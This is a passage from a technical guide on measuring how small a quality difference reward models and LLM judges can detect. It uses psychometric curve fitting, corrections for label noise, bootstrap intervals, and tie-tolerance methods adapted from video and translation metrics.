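The groups have different boundaries in each dataset, so these results don't give a threshold in rating points. But Cao and colleagues also tested generative reward models, which compare two recordings in words before scoring them, on pairs with a difference of at most 0.5 points. With ordinary training, accuracy was 57.4% on one dataset and 62.8% on another. When they gave the models a larger reward for ranking close pairs correctly and a smaller penalty for ranking them incorrectly, accuracy rose to 60.7% and 65.1%, respectively.

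If average accuracy is 60%, the differences are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 rating points, and the curve is nearly straight in that range, then accuracy is about 70% at a difference of 0.5. This would put the apparent JND slightly above half a rating point.

The real JND could be much smaller because the MOS labels are noisy too. Suppose eight listeners rate each recording and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two averages then has a standard error of 0.5. If small true differences are all about equally common, a pair with a measured difference of 0.1 has a 42% chance of being labeled the wrong way round, so even a perfect reward model would appear to get 42% of such pairs wrong. The high error rates on the closest pairs therefore don't by themselves show that the models can't detect the difference.

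### Counting requirements

We can write responses that differ by a known number of requirements instead of measuring the quality of existing ones. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* for ten tasks with five requirements each. The lowest response to each task met none of the requirements, the next met the first, the next met the first two, and so on. They kept the lengths similar, with the longer response in a pair at most 7.3% longer than the shorter.

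The study tested three generative judges (language models that compare two responses and may declare a tie), not scalar reward models. It is named after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. The equivalent here is a judge naming a winner between two identical responses.

All three judges correctly declared a tie in all 40 comparisons of identical, non-empty responses. But Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in all 80 comparisons where both responses were empty or contained only spaces. Combining its two results would give an error rate of 67%, which is misleading because it made no errors on ordinary text.

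Usami and colleagues also compared differently worded responses that met the same requirements:

| Judge | Names a winner when requirements are equal | Correct with one more requirement | Correct with five more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26% | 94% | 100% |

By the 75% criterion, the JND is at most one requirement for both Qwen judges and between one and five for Llama. But the position of the responses strongly affected Llama's verdicts. In 58 of the 60 pairs with equal requirements, it chose the same position after the researchers swapped the responses. This position bias would also explain much of its 61% accuracy. If Llama never declared a tie and never chose the worse response in both orders, it chose the better one in both orders for only 22% of pairs and chose the same position both times for the other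 78%.

The researchers also tried a stricter prompt with Qwen2.5-32B. It stopped the judge from naming a winner when the requirements were equal, but accuracy on pairs that differed by one requirement fell from 94% to 50% because the judge now called many of them ties.

A higher tie threshold could produce this result without any change in noise. In the normal model we used for Ben, the original figures of 26% and 94% imply a noise of 0.37 requirements and a tie threshold of 0.42. Raising the threshold to 1 would reduce accuracy to 50%, and the judge would name a winner between equal responses only 0.7% of the time. But the results from the stricter prompt would fit almost any noise below about 0.4, so the judge's ability to detect differences might have improved or become slightly worse. Usami and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that the stricter prompt did not reduce this ability.

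They also tested judges on 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, this time randomising the order of prompts and responses. A stricter prompt reduced Qwen2.5-32B's wrong choices from 35 to 16 out of 204 comparisons, but it also reduced correct choices from 168 to 120 and increased ties from 1 to 67. On the same tasks, two newer judges lost only 1 to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. How much accuracy is lost with a strict prompt evidently depends on the judge, though the newer judges also ran with different settings.

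Usami and colleagues caution against generalising from the requirement test, which used ten artificial tasks, one random seed and no human ratings. They tried the strict prompt on only one judge, at few quality levels and without randomising the order of the tests, so the drop to 50% may have other causes. They also limit their results to particular combinations of model, prompt and software, not to whole families of models.

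For scalar reward models, the pairs with different numbers of requirements would be more useful than the exact duplicates, which would mostly check the software.

One requirement may be worth much more than another. A recipe that omits the oven temperature is worse than one that omits a serving suggestion, though each misses one requirement. Adding requirements in a fixed order makes this harder to notice, because the first step of a task always adds the same one. A researcher could have a panel rate the responses at each level and express each step in rating points. Varying the order of the requirements would also help.

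If some requirements always take priority over others, we may know which response is better but not by how much. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares responses to legal questions first on whether they should have attempted an answer, then on faithfulness to the source, correctness and completeness. The first criterion on which two responses differ decides the winner. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 had a winner and the rest were discarded as ties. We can't infer from this ranking whether a small lapse in faithfulness is worse than a seriously incomplete answer.

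Researchers can also create differences by damaging a good response. *IsoVRBench* (2026) does this with video, for example by shuffling a clip's frames. With ties excluded, nine reward models preferred the original to the shuffled version in 43% to 61% of cases. The original is clearly better, but the size of this difference can't be measured in the same unit as the difference between a stronger and a weaker video generator. Rankings also depend on how ties are counted. VisionReward, which produced ties in 21% of all pairs, ranked second when ties were excluded and seventh when they counted as errors.

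### Checking answers with a program

For mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is correct. This removes most human disagreement, but a right-or-wrong check gives only one size of utility difference. The ties subset of RewardBench 2 contains prompts with several correct answers, which adds pairs with no difference in correctness, but it doesn't add differences of intermediate size.

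Usami and colleagues also built 96 programming tasks, each with a correct program, an equivalent one written differently, and a faulty one. The programs accept only a limited set of inputs, so the researchers could check all 51,960 possible inputs and confirm that the two correct programs always agreed and that the faulty one failed at least once. Three judges, different from those in the requirement test, declared a tie for every equivalent pair and preferred the correct program to the faulty one at least 95% of the time. The equivalent pairs have an unusually reliable utility difference of zero, as long as utility means only correctness on those inputs, since one program could still be faster or easier to read.

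We could get intermediate steps by counting the tests a program passes, weighting each test by how often users need its input. The weights would make equal steps in the score closer to equal in value, since a program that fails only on an empty list may be nearly as useful as a perfect one, while a program that fails on every common input is useless. The remaining errors would come from inputs that the tests don't cover.

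When robotics researchers write the reward function themselves, they can measure true reward differences on a continuous scale. In *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a model learns to estimate rewards from camera images, and its accuracy can be compared with the true difference. The model ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when the difference was between 0.06 and 0.7, but its accuracy fell for larger differences. The researchers attribute this drop to robots in the test data that began moving randomly after completing the task. Because of the drop, 0.06 would not count as the resolution limit at 80% accuracy.

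### A stronger reward model as the reference

Scoring responses with a stronger reward model takes little work and gives a number for every response. If it is a Bradley-Terry model, a one-point increase in score means the same change in the predicted log odds of a response being preferred, anywhere on the scale. But the predictions may be poorly calibrated, and people can agree almost unanimously about a difference that hardly matters.

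*DualEval* (2026) shows how many errors a reference model might introduce. It compares two reward models with human preferences on pairs that had a clear winner:

| Type of prompt | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 74% | 57% |
| Mathematics | 88% | 71% |
| Miscellaneous | 72% | 66% |
| General | 74% | 60% |

Even the better model disagreed with people on 12% to 28% of pairs. These pairs exclude human ties, so its error rate would probably be higher on pairs close enough to test a resolution limit.

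The reference model and the tested model may share errors, as retrained copies of one model can, particularly if they learned from similar preferences or were built on the same language model. If both favor longer responses, for example, the tested model could seem to detect quality when it is only detecting length. A reference based on software tests or independent human ratings would be safer.

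### How wrong labels distort the curve

Suppose a reward model orders a proportion P of pairs correctly, and a proportion q of the labels are wrong. The model agrees with a label if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the observed agreement is

$$A = P(1-q) + (1-P)q = q + (1-2q)P$$

A model with a true accuracy of 90% will therefore appear to be 74% accurate when 20% of the labels are wrong:

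| True accuracy | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 58% | 56% | 54% |
| 75% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 66% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Wrong labels flatten the curve and make the JND appear larger. If 20% of labels are wrong at every utility difference, the model agrees with 75% of the labels only when its true accuracy is 92%. On Thurstone's curve, this makes the apparent JND about twice the real one. If more than 25% of labels are wrong, even a perfect model agrees with fewer than 75% of them.

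Such error rates are realistic. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers who knew the reward function encouraged people to follow a particular rule when comparing outcomes. Only about 75% of the people's labels matched the rule. Some mismatches may have come from people using a different rule rather than making mistakes, but either would distort the curve if the intended rule defined utility.

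Label errors are usually more common for close pairs. Suppose the labels come from a judge with the same psychometric function as the reward model. When both are 75% accurate, they agree on only 62.5% of pairs. They reach 75% agreement when both are 85% accurate, so the apparent JND is 1.56 times the real one.

If we know the error rate, we can reverse the formula:

$$P = \frac{A-q}{1-2q}$$

One way to estimate q is to have two people label the same pairs independently. If each is wrong 20% of the time, they will agree on 68% of pairs. When labels are poor, however, a small error in q can greatly change the corrected accuracy. If the reward model agrees with 65% of the labels, its true accuracy is 87.5% if q is 30%, but 100% if q is 35%.

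It also fails if the model and the labelers make the same mistakes, for example because both favor long responses. If the model is 90% accurate and the labels are wrong 20% of the time, agreement is 90% when the model is wrong only where the labels are, and 70% when they are never wrong on the same pair. Shared biases can also distort the estimate of q, because two labelers with the same bias agree more often than they would if their errors were independent.

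Discarding uncertain pairs makes the remaining labels more reliable but may remove the pairs with small utility differences that we need. In HelpSteer2, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.49 for the original preferences. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying answers, pairs with wide disagreement and pairs with an average preference near 0. Many of the pairs near 0 probably have small utility differences, so a JND measured on the rest would depend heavily on extrapolation.

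Forcing people to choose has the opposite problem. In a small study for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they agreed with a language-model judge's correctness scores 41 times, or 72%. If they had tossed a coin for the 39 ties, the expected agreement across all 96 pairs would have been 63%. Recording the ties, as with Ben's choices, is better.

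### When competent raters disagree

Raters can disagree without any of them making a mistake. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two responses. All seven found response A warmer and response B more direct, but they weighed these qualities differently, so three preferred A overall and four preferred B. If we treated the majority verdict as the truth, we would count the other three labels as errors and get an error rate of 43%.

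*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) likewise found that either response can be acceptable depending on the criterion. HelpSteer3's developers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, because they considered such pairs either too subjective or a sign that annotators had missed something important. More careful annotators would miss less, but they would still disagree about subjective pairs.

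Asking the same raters to repeat a comparison can help distinguish noise from genuine disagreement. Suppose two pairs each divide raters equally. For the first pair, every rater is unsure and picks at random, so they give the same answer twice only half the time. For the second, half the raters always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, so their answers never change and more labels would only confirm the split.

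Both pairs have an average utility difference of about zero if the two groups in the second pair feel equally strongly, but no rater considers the responses in the second pair equal. A reward model that scores A higher favors one group over the other, which is different from failing to detect that the responses are equally good.

A test therefore has to specify whose utility it measures. If it measures the average for a stated group, the second pair is a tie. If it measures a single quality such as warmth, the pair from *JudgeProfile* has a clear winner, because all seven people agreed that A was warmer. If the test is only meant to measure how small an error the model can detect, it may be best to exclude pairs with stable disagreement and report how many were excluded.

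## Estimating the threshold from test results

Psychologists' standard method for estimating a just-noticeable difference (JND) is to test an observer at several stimulus levels, fit a curve to the share of correct answers at each level, and read off the level at which the curve reaches the chosen rate. *Psychlab* (2018) brought this method to reinforcement-learning agents, for example to measure how small a letter they can see. *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (2024) fits such curves to an image classifier and to human experts, but uses an estimate of uncertainty on the horizontal axis because it has no true signal strength. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), an image model judges which of two charts shows the stronger correlation, and its JNDs closely match those of people.

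Psychologists have tested the individual steps below on human observers, but their combination into a test of language reward models is new and untested.

### The procedure

1. **Fix the utility scale and the success rate.** For example, utility could be the average rating from a stated panel on a seven-point scale, and the rate 75%. Choosing the rate after seeing the results would let the tester pick a flattering one.
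2. **Choose the utility differences.** Some should be small enough that the model is barely better than chance, some should be near the expected JND, and at least one should be so large that the model ought to be right almost every time.
3. **Balance length and style.** At each difference, the better response should be the longer one in half of the pairs, and both responses should use the same formatting.
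4. **Score the pairs.** Count a pair as correct if the better response gets the higher score, and give half credit for equal scores. Keep the batch size and numerical precision constant.
5. **Fit a curve** to the share of correct pairs at each difference.
6. **Report the JND with an interval**, together with the prompts, the sources of the responses and the accuracy at the largest difference.

To check the third step, one can apply the rule "the longer response is better" to the same pairs and plot its accuracy against the utility difference. According to *Psychlab*, a flat curve means that the feature on the horizontal axis has no effect on performance. The length rule's curve should stay flat at 50%. If it rises, a reward model could do well on the test by measuring length.

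### A worked example

Suppose a reward model scores 200 pairs at each of five utility differences, measured in rating points. These results are invented:

| Utility difference | Correct out of 200 | Share correct | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 114 | 57% | 57.1% |
| 0.5 | 128 | 64% | 64.0% |
| 1 | 152 | 76% | 76.4% |
| 2 | 184 | 92% | 92.5% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% | 99.8% |

The curve is Φ(Δu/τ), which is Thurstone's with τ = √2σ. To find τ, we calculate how probable the observed results would be for each possible value and pick the value that makes them most probable. With $k_i$ correct pairs out of $n_i$ at difference $\Delta u_i$, this means maximising

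$$\sum_i \Big[k_i \ln \Phi(\Delta u_i/\tau) + (n_i-k_i)\ln\big(1-\Phi(\Delta u_i/\tau)\big)\Big]$$

The best-fitting value is τ = 1.39, which gives a JND of 0.674 × 1.39 = 0.94 points. With τ = 1.2, the same results would be about 14 times less probable. The counts came from a curve with τ = 1.41 and a JND of 0.95, rounded to whole pairs, so the fit is close to the true values.

A logistic curve fits the same counts with a JND of 0.89, so the choice of curve matters little at 75%. The normal curve reaches 99% at a difference of 3.2 points and the logistic curve at 3.7.

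### An interval that respects the prompts

If all 1,000 pairs were independent, the standard error of the JND would be 6.6% of its value, and the 95% interval would run from 0.83 to 1.08. But pairs from the same prompt are rarely independent. If a reward model scores answers to a question about tax law by the wrong criteria, it will probably misrank several pairs of those answers.

Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, deal with the same problem in human observers, whose attention drifts between blocks of trials. In their model, the chance of a correct answer varies randomly from block to block. If each block has N trials and two results from the same block have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the share correct is larger than for independent trials by a factor of

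$$1 + (N-1)\rho$$

In the example, each prompt is a block. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 100 prompts, each supplying ten pairs at a single utility difference, and the correlation is 0.1. The factor is then 1.9, so the pairs give about as much information as 526 independent ones. The standard error grows by 38%, and the interval widens to between 0.80 and 1.14.

With this correlation, 100 prompts can never give more information than 1,000 independent pairs, however many responses the tester collects for each prompt. The tester can raise this limit by adding new prompts.

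A better test would use every prompt at every utility difference, so that hard prompts don't collect at one end of the curve. The simple formula no longer applies, because results from the same prompt are then correlated across differences too. We can use the bootstrap, which Wichmann and Hill use in *The Psychometric Function II* to find intervals for thresholds and slopes. We draw 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keep all the pairs from each drawn prompt together. We then fit the curve again, record the JND, and repeat the whole process a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the recorded JNDs.

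Schütt and colleagues warn that bootstrap intervals for psychometric curves can be too narrow, and they offer a Bayesian method. In simulations with moderate variation between blocks, its 95% intervals contained the true threshold 92% to 97% of the time. With very strong variation, this fell to around 80%. In their tests, treating two separate blocks as one did no harm, but splitting a real block in two could make the intervals too narrow. If a tester isn't sure whether two similar prompts are independent, it is therefore safer to keep them in the same block.

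None of these intervals accounts for errors in the utility differences. If noisy ratings have flattened the curve, testing more prompts will narrow the interval but won't correct the bias in the estimated JND.

### Fixed differences or adaptive testing

Adaptive methods choose each utility difference to test based on the previous answers. A staircase might make the difference smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after every mistake. It settles at the difference where the probability of two correct answers in a row is one half, which means an accuracy of √0.5, or about 71%. QUEST, another adaptive method, keeps a running estimate of the threshold. *Learning to Observe* (2019) explains that QUEST saves trials by testing the differences most likely to be the threshold.

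Adaptive methods make sense for people, who answer one question at a time and get tired. A reward model can score thousands of pairs in minutes, and finding out the utility differences takes the most work. If a tester already has a pool of rated pairs, it's better to score the whole pool, because choosing pairs adaptively wouldn't save any meaningful effort. A staircase would also soon use up the pairs near the threshold, and showing them again wouldn't help because the reward model would give them the same scores.

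Adaptive selection can help when each new pair costs money, for instance because a panel has to rate it, or when the judge is a person or a slow language model. Even then, testing near the threshold isn't the most efficient choice for the curve in the example. We can compare designs by the standard error that 1,000 independent pairs would give:

| Where the pairs are | Standard error of the JND |
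|---|---|
| Spread over the five differences | 6.6% |
| All at the JND (0.94 points) | 6.4% |
| All at 2.2 points, where accuracy is 94% | 4.1% |

Putting every pair at the JND would hardly improve on the fixed design. Pairs at 2.2 points are more informative because a small change in τ has a large effect on how rare errors are there.

However, the last design depends entirely on the assumed curve. Results at one difference fit a normal curve, a logistic curve or almost any other equally well, and a few errors unrelated to the utility difference would badly distort the estimate. A sensible compromise is to run a small pilot with widely spaced differences, then collect most of the remaining pairs at differences between one and about two JNDs, while keeping some at both extremes.

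The tester should fit a curve to all the results afterwards, whichever method chose the pairs. *Psychophysics with children* simulates observers who sometimes answer without paying attention. In these simulations, fitting a curve gave less biased thresholds than taking QUEST's own estimate or averaging the points at which a staircase changed direction.

The selection must also depend only on the utility differences, not on the reward model's scores. Choosing pairs that the model scored almost equally, to focus on hard cases, would over-represent its mistakes and make the measured JND far too large.

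### Errors that persist at large differences

The curve in the example approaches 100%, but a reward model may keep making mistakes however large the difference. It might always prefer a boxed answer, for example, even to a far better one without a box. We can include such errors by adding a parameter λ for the error rate that remains at very large differences:

$$\psi(\Delta u) = \lambda + (1-2\lambda)\,\Phi(\Delta u/\tau)$$

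The curve still starts at 50% but now levels off at 1 − λ. It behaves as if the model tossed a coin on a share 2λ of the pairs. If it levels off at 90%, λ is 0.1, and reaching 75% requires Φ(Δu/τ) = 0.8125. With τ = 1.41, the JND rises from 0.95 to 1.25 points:

| Curve levels off at | JND when τ = 1.41 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 |
| 95% | 1.08 |
| 90% | 1.25 |
| 80% | 1.96 |
| 76% | 2.93 |
| 75% or lower | None |

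If the curve levels off below 75%, the model has no 75% JND. The report should state this, because fitting software that assumes a ceiling of 100% will still return an estimate.

Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, show that assuming λ is zero can badly distort the fitted curve. In their example, an observer completes six blocks of up to 50 trials and answers every trial at the highest level correctly, then blinks during one last easy trial and guesses wrong. This single mistake cuts the fitted slope from 1.05 to 0.56 if λ is fixed at zero, but hardly changes it if λ is estimated along with the other parameters. In their simulations, adding more data narrows the interval around the estimate without reducing the error, so the true value often falls outside it.

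A second set of invented results, from a curve with τ = 1.41 that levels off at 90%, shows the same effect. Out of 200 pairs at each difference, the model orders 111, 122, 142, 167 and 180 correctly. Fitting a curve without λ gives τ = 2.6 and a JND of 1.75, which is 40% too large. The poor fit is a warning sign. The curve predicts 65% at a difference of 1 point, where the model scored 71%, and 94% at 4 points, where it scored 90%.

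Estimating λ requires pairs with very large differences. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a program for fitting these curves, notes that researchers often let λ vary without testing anywhere near the top of the curve, so their data contain almost no information about λ. Errors on the easiest pairs aren't enough by themselves to estimate it. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* points out that they can also come from low sensitivity or too narrow a range of stimuli. If the largest difference in the first example had been 2 points, the 92% accuracy there could have been a ceiling or a point on a rising curve.

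The usual limits on λ need to change for reward models. Wichmann and Hill allow at most 6%, because they think a person who makes careless mistakes more often needs extra encouragement or may need to be replaced. This limit rules out any curve that levels off at 90%. People's lapses may also depend on effort. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which stronger incentives make lapses rarer. A reward model doesn't have lapses of attention, so its errors at large differences probably have identifiable causes.

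Wichmann and Hill also define the threshold on the underlying curve, after removing the effect of lapses. In the second data set, their threshold would stay near 0.95, although the accuracy users get reaches 75% only at 1.25. Their definition suits psychologists who want to measure eyesight without counting errors caused by blinking. For a reward model, the persistent errors do as much harm as any others, so the JND should include them, with τ and λ reported alongside it.

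Wrong labels can produce exactly the same curve, and checking for them means reading the pairs. In the second data set, the model got only 20 pairs wrong at a difference of 4 points, so new raters could check each one.

### When one number misleads

A JND for a whole test set averages over prompts, subjects and levels of quality, which may have different thresholds. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, both people and the image model could detect smaller differences between strong correlations than between weak ones. To check whether a reward model's threshold also depends on quality, a tester can group the pairs by the quality of the worse response and fit a separate curve to each group.

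Pooling groups with different thresholds flattens the curve. Schütt and colleagues simulated an observer whose threshold drifted between about 0.6 and 1.4 units. The curve fitted to all the answers was 3% to 26% wider than the observer's curve at any one moment, although the estimated threshold was about right. For a reward model, the curve must pass through 50% at a difference of zero, so a change in its width usually also changes the JND.

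If the mix of subjects varies with the utility difference, it can completely hide the effect of that difference. Suppose a reward model has a JND of 0.5 points on everyday chat and 2 points on programming. If all the pairs with a difference of 0.5 are chat and all those with a difference of 2 are programming, the model will score 75% on both. The curve will look flat, as if making the difference four times as large had no effect. Each subject's share of the pairs should therefore be the same at every difference.

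Fitting a separate curve for each subject and quality level takes a lot of data. In Wichmann and Hill's simulations, 120 trials were too few for reliable estimates with some choices of test levels, while 480 gave essentially unbiased estimates. Five subjects at three quality levels would require 15 curves, or 7,200 pairs at 480 per curve. The curve used here has fewer parameters than theirs and might need somewhat fewer pairs, but correlations between pairs increase the number needed.

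Estimates from small groups also vary by chance. If we divide the 1,000 pairs in the first example equally among five subjects, the standard error for each subject is about 15%, even if all the pairs are independent. Five subjects with identical thresholds would then typically give JNDs from about 0.8 to 1.1. A tester who reported only the best and worst subjects could easily mistake this spread for a real difference.

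### Comparing two reward models

To compare two reward models, we should have both score the same pairs. Some pairs are hard for both models, perhaps because the panel's ratings were wrong, and the effect of these pairs partly cancels when we compare the results. To get an interval for the comparison, we fit both models' curves to each bootstrap sample of prompts and record the ratio of their JNDs. This ratio doesn't depend on the unit of utility, since using a 70-point scale instead of a seven-point one would make both JNDs ten times as large.

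Suppose model A has a JND of 0.94 and model B has one of 1.03, a ratio of 1.10. Each estimate has a standard error of 9.1%, as in the example with correlated prompts. If the two estimates have a 0.5 correlation because the models scored the same pairs, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.92 to 1.32. With a separate set of pairs for each model, it would run from 0.85 to 1.42.

The first interval includes 1, so the difference between A and B isn't statistically significant. But this doesn't show that they have equal resolution, because B's JND could be 30% larger than A's. A very small test would almost never find a significant difference, even between a good reward model and a very bad one.

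To show that two models are practically equal, the tester must first say how large a difference would matter. Suppose a developer decides in advance that JNDs within 25% of each other are close enough, so the ratio must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. The usual method requires the whole 90% interval to lie inside these limits, which is equivalent to testing each limit at the 5% level. In the example, the 90% interval runs from 0.95 to 1.28, so the tester can conclude neither that the models differ nor that they are practically equal. With about 40% more prompts and the same estimates, the interval would fit inside the limits.

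The ratio may still not show a difference in the shape of the curves. The invented models Close and Even had the same average accuracy, and Even has the smaller JND. However, Even sometimes picks a response that is three points worse, which Close never does. A comparison should therefore also give each model's accuracy at every utility difference, particularly the largest.

### Separating discrimination from thresholds in judges

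Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrow a related method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates students' ability and the properties of exam questions from the same set of answers. Choi and colleagues use it to study language models that rate responses on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. The probability that a judge gives response j a rating of at least k is

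$$P(Y_j \geq k) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha(\theta_j-\beta_k))}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the estimated quality of the response. The threshold $\beta_k$ is the quality at which the judge gives a rating of $k$ or higher half the time, so a strict judge has higher thresholds than a lenient one. The discrimination $\alpha$ measures how sharply the ratings respond to quality. Raising the probability of a rating of $k$ or higher from 50% to 75% takes an increase in quality of $(\ln 3)/\alpha$. This increase is the quantity most like a JND, and it depends on $\alpha$ rather than $\beta_k$, which only marks a boundary between ratings.

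To estimate these values, Choi and colleagues gave each judge four versions of the same instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with added line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. Each version has its own α and β, but the quality of a response is the same across all four. They then measured how much a judge's use of the scale changes between versions, and what share of the variation in estimated quality is not due to estimation error. They call this share reliability and consider 0.7 acceptable.

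None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. On responses from HelpSteer2, reliability was between 0.64 and 0.86 for helpfulness but only between 0.40 and 0.68 for coherence. Reliability also depended on the rating scale. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of dialogue, its reliability was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. A seven-point scale did not consistently improve reliability further. A judge may therefore be able to detect differences that it cannot report on a coarse scale.

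A judge can be reliable in this sense without being accurate, because the quality θ comes from the judge's own ratings and any error that repeats across the four versions becomes part of θ. With images, reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96 although the judges' ratings had almost no correlation with people's. Choi and colleagues suggest that the judges were assessing something different from what people assess.

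The method also works only for ratings, and Choi and colleagues leave pairwise comparisons to future work. It could still help measure resolution if a tester replaced θ with utilities from a panel or a program. α would then measure how sharply a judge's ratings respond to real differences in quality, and a judge could no longer score well just by being consistent.

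## Choosing the score gap that counts as a tie

If a reward model scores two responses to a prompt 4.2 and 3.9, the tie tolerance ε determines whether the gap of 0.3 is treated as a real difference. ε is the largest gap that counts as a tie. Engineers who test video and translation metrics have worked on the same problem for longer, and their methods can be adapted to reward models.

### The resolving power of a video metric

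A video quality metric is a program that scores how badly compression or transmission has damaged a clip, so that broadcasters don't need a panel of viewers each time. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) sets technical standards for broadcasting. ITU's *Methodological framework for specifying accuracy and cross-calibration of video quality metrics* (2004) defines a metric's resolving power as the smallest difference in its scores that goes with a statistically significant difference in viewers' ratings. The calculation has seven steps:

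1. For each clip, record the metric's score, the number of viewers, and the mean and variance of their ratings.
2. Rescale the ratings to run from 0 (no damage) to 1 (the most damage), and fit a curve that converts the metric's scores to the same scale.
3. For each pair of clips, calculate how strongly the ratings support the metric's ordering, as a z-score.
4. Convert each z-score to a probability p = Φ(z) and plot it against the difference between the two metric scores.
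5. Sort the differences into 19 overlapping bins, each a tenth of the full range wide, and average p in each bin.
6. Draw a curve through the averages.
7. Choose a probability, such as 75%, 90% or 95%, and read off the difference at which the curve reaches it.

If i is the clip that the metric scores as more damaged, the z-score in step 3 is

$$z = \frac{S_i - S_j}{\sqrt{V_i/N_i + V_j/N_j}}$$

where S is the mean rating, V the variance and N the number of viewers. Suppose 24 people rate each clip, the means are 0.4 and 0.3, and both variances are 0.04. Then z is 1.73 and p is 96%. If the metric had ordered the clips the other way, z would be −1.73 and p only 4%, which would pull down the average in that bin.

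In *Accuracy and cross-calibration of video quality metrics*, Brill, Lubin and colleagues (2004) applied the method to the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a simple measure of pixel errors, and JNDmetrix, which uses a model of human vision. At 90%, PSNR's resolving power was 0.14 and JNDmetrix's was 0.15, on the scale from 0 to 1. At 95%, they were 0.20 and 0.18, so which metric looks finer depends on the chosen probability.

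Despite its name, resolving power is closer to a tie tolerance than to a resolution limit, because it is found by taking a score gap and checking whether viewers agree with it. It also depends on panel size. With six viewers per clip instead of 24, p in the example falls from 96% to 81%, even with the same metric and clips. With unlimited viewers, p would be 100% for every pair that the metric ordered correctly and 0% for every other pair. The average in each bin would then be the share of pairs ordered correctly at that score gap, which is what a user wants to know.

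In *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons*, Pinson reports that industry rejected resolving power because its thresholds were so large that even the best metric seemed to have little practical value. Pinson blames three flaws. The method analyzes ratings and metric scores with different statistical tools, which favors the ratings. Its results depend heavily on experimental details such as the number of viewers and the range of quality. It also assumes the viewers' verdicts are perfect.

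Step 2 causes another problem for a reward model. ITU compares every clip with every other, but a reward model's scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so a single curve can't convert scores from different prompts to a common scale. A tester would have to skip the conversion and use only score gaps between responses to the same prompt.

### Four possible outcomes

ITU also describes a second method, which sets one threshold for the viewers and another for the metric. Viewers count as seeing no difference between two clips if their ratings don't differ significantly, and the metric ties two clips if its scores differ by less than its threshold. Each pair then has one of four outcomes:

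| Viewers' ratings | Metric ranks A higher | Metric ties A and B | Metric ranks B higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | Correct decision | False tie | False ranking |
| No significant difference | False differentiation | Correct decision | False differentiation |
| B is better | False ranking | False tie | Correct decision |

Raising the metric's threshold reduces false rankings and false differentiations but adds false ties. In ITU's example, which uses an invented metric, viewers saw no significant difference in 48% of pairs, so a threshold large enough to tie every pair would be correct 48% of the time. ITU suggests choosing the threshold that gives the most correct decisions, or weighting each kind of error and choosing the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors. It considers false ties the least harmful and false rankings the worst.

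According to Pinson, this method wasn't widely adopted either, partly because it offered many possible thresholds without recommending one. Pinson instead allows a metric as many errors as a second laboratory would make. When two competent laboratories tested the same clips, they found significant differences in opposite directions on at most 1% of pairs. On up to 31% of pairs, only one laboratory found a significant difference. Pinson attributes half of that 31% to false differentiation and adds the 1%, which gives an allowed error rate of 16.5%. The tolerance is the score gap at which false rankings and false differentiations together make up 16.5% of pairs.

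When Pinson set no tolerance and treated every difference in score as real, two video metrics had false-ranking rates of 19% and 22%, worse than the 10% to 13% typical of one person judging informally. But Pinson warns against using the new tolerance to compare metrics, because it depends on how each metric spreads out its scores. In the published results, the tolerance has no clear relation to accuracy.

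### Tie calibration

Machine translation researchers developed a similar method while working on a different problem. Professional translators mark the errors in each translation, and its score is the total weighted by severity. Many translations of the same sentence therefore tie, often because they contain no errors. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) analysed English-German data in which 53% of pairs had equal human scores. Metric-X, one of the best automatic metrics, gave equal scores to only 0.7% of pairs.

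Older statistics for comparing metrics with human raters gave no credit for recognising ties. One of them was easy to exploit because it left out any sentence for which a metric gave all translations the same score. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded Metric-X's scores into a few groups, this removed many hard sentences from the test, and the metric's correlation with human scores rose substantially.

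They proposed a version of pairwise accuracy that counts correct ties. In ITU's terms, it is the share of correct decisions:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \text{pairs tied correctly}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

By this measure, Metric-X was right on 32.5% of the English-German pairs, while a dummy metric that gave every translation the same score was right on 53.4%. Tie calibration makes the comparison fairer by finding the ε that gives each metric its highest accuracy. It sorts the pairs by score gap, starts with ε = 0, and turns pairs into ties one at a time, from the smallest gap upwards. It updates the accuracy whenever the gap changes and keeps the best ε. With ε = 0.04, Metric-X's accuracy rose to 60.5%. The search is fast, and using a random tenth of the pairs gave almost the same ε.

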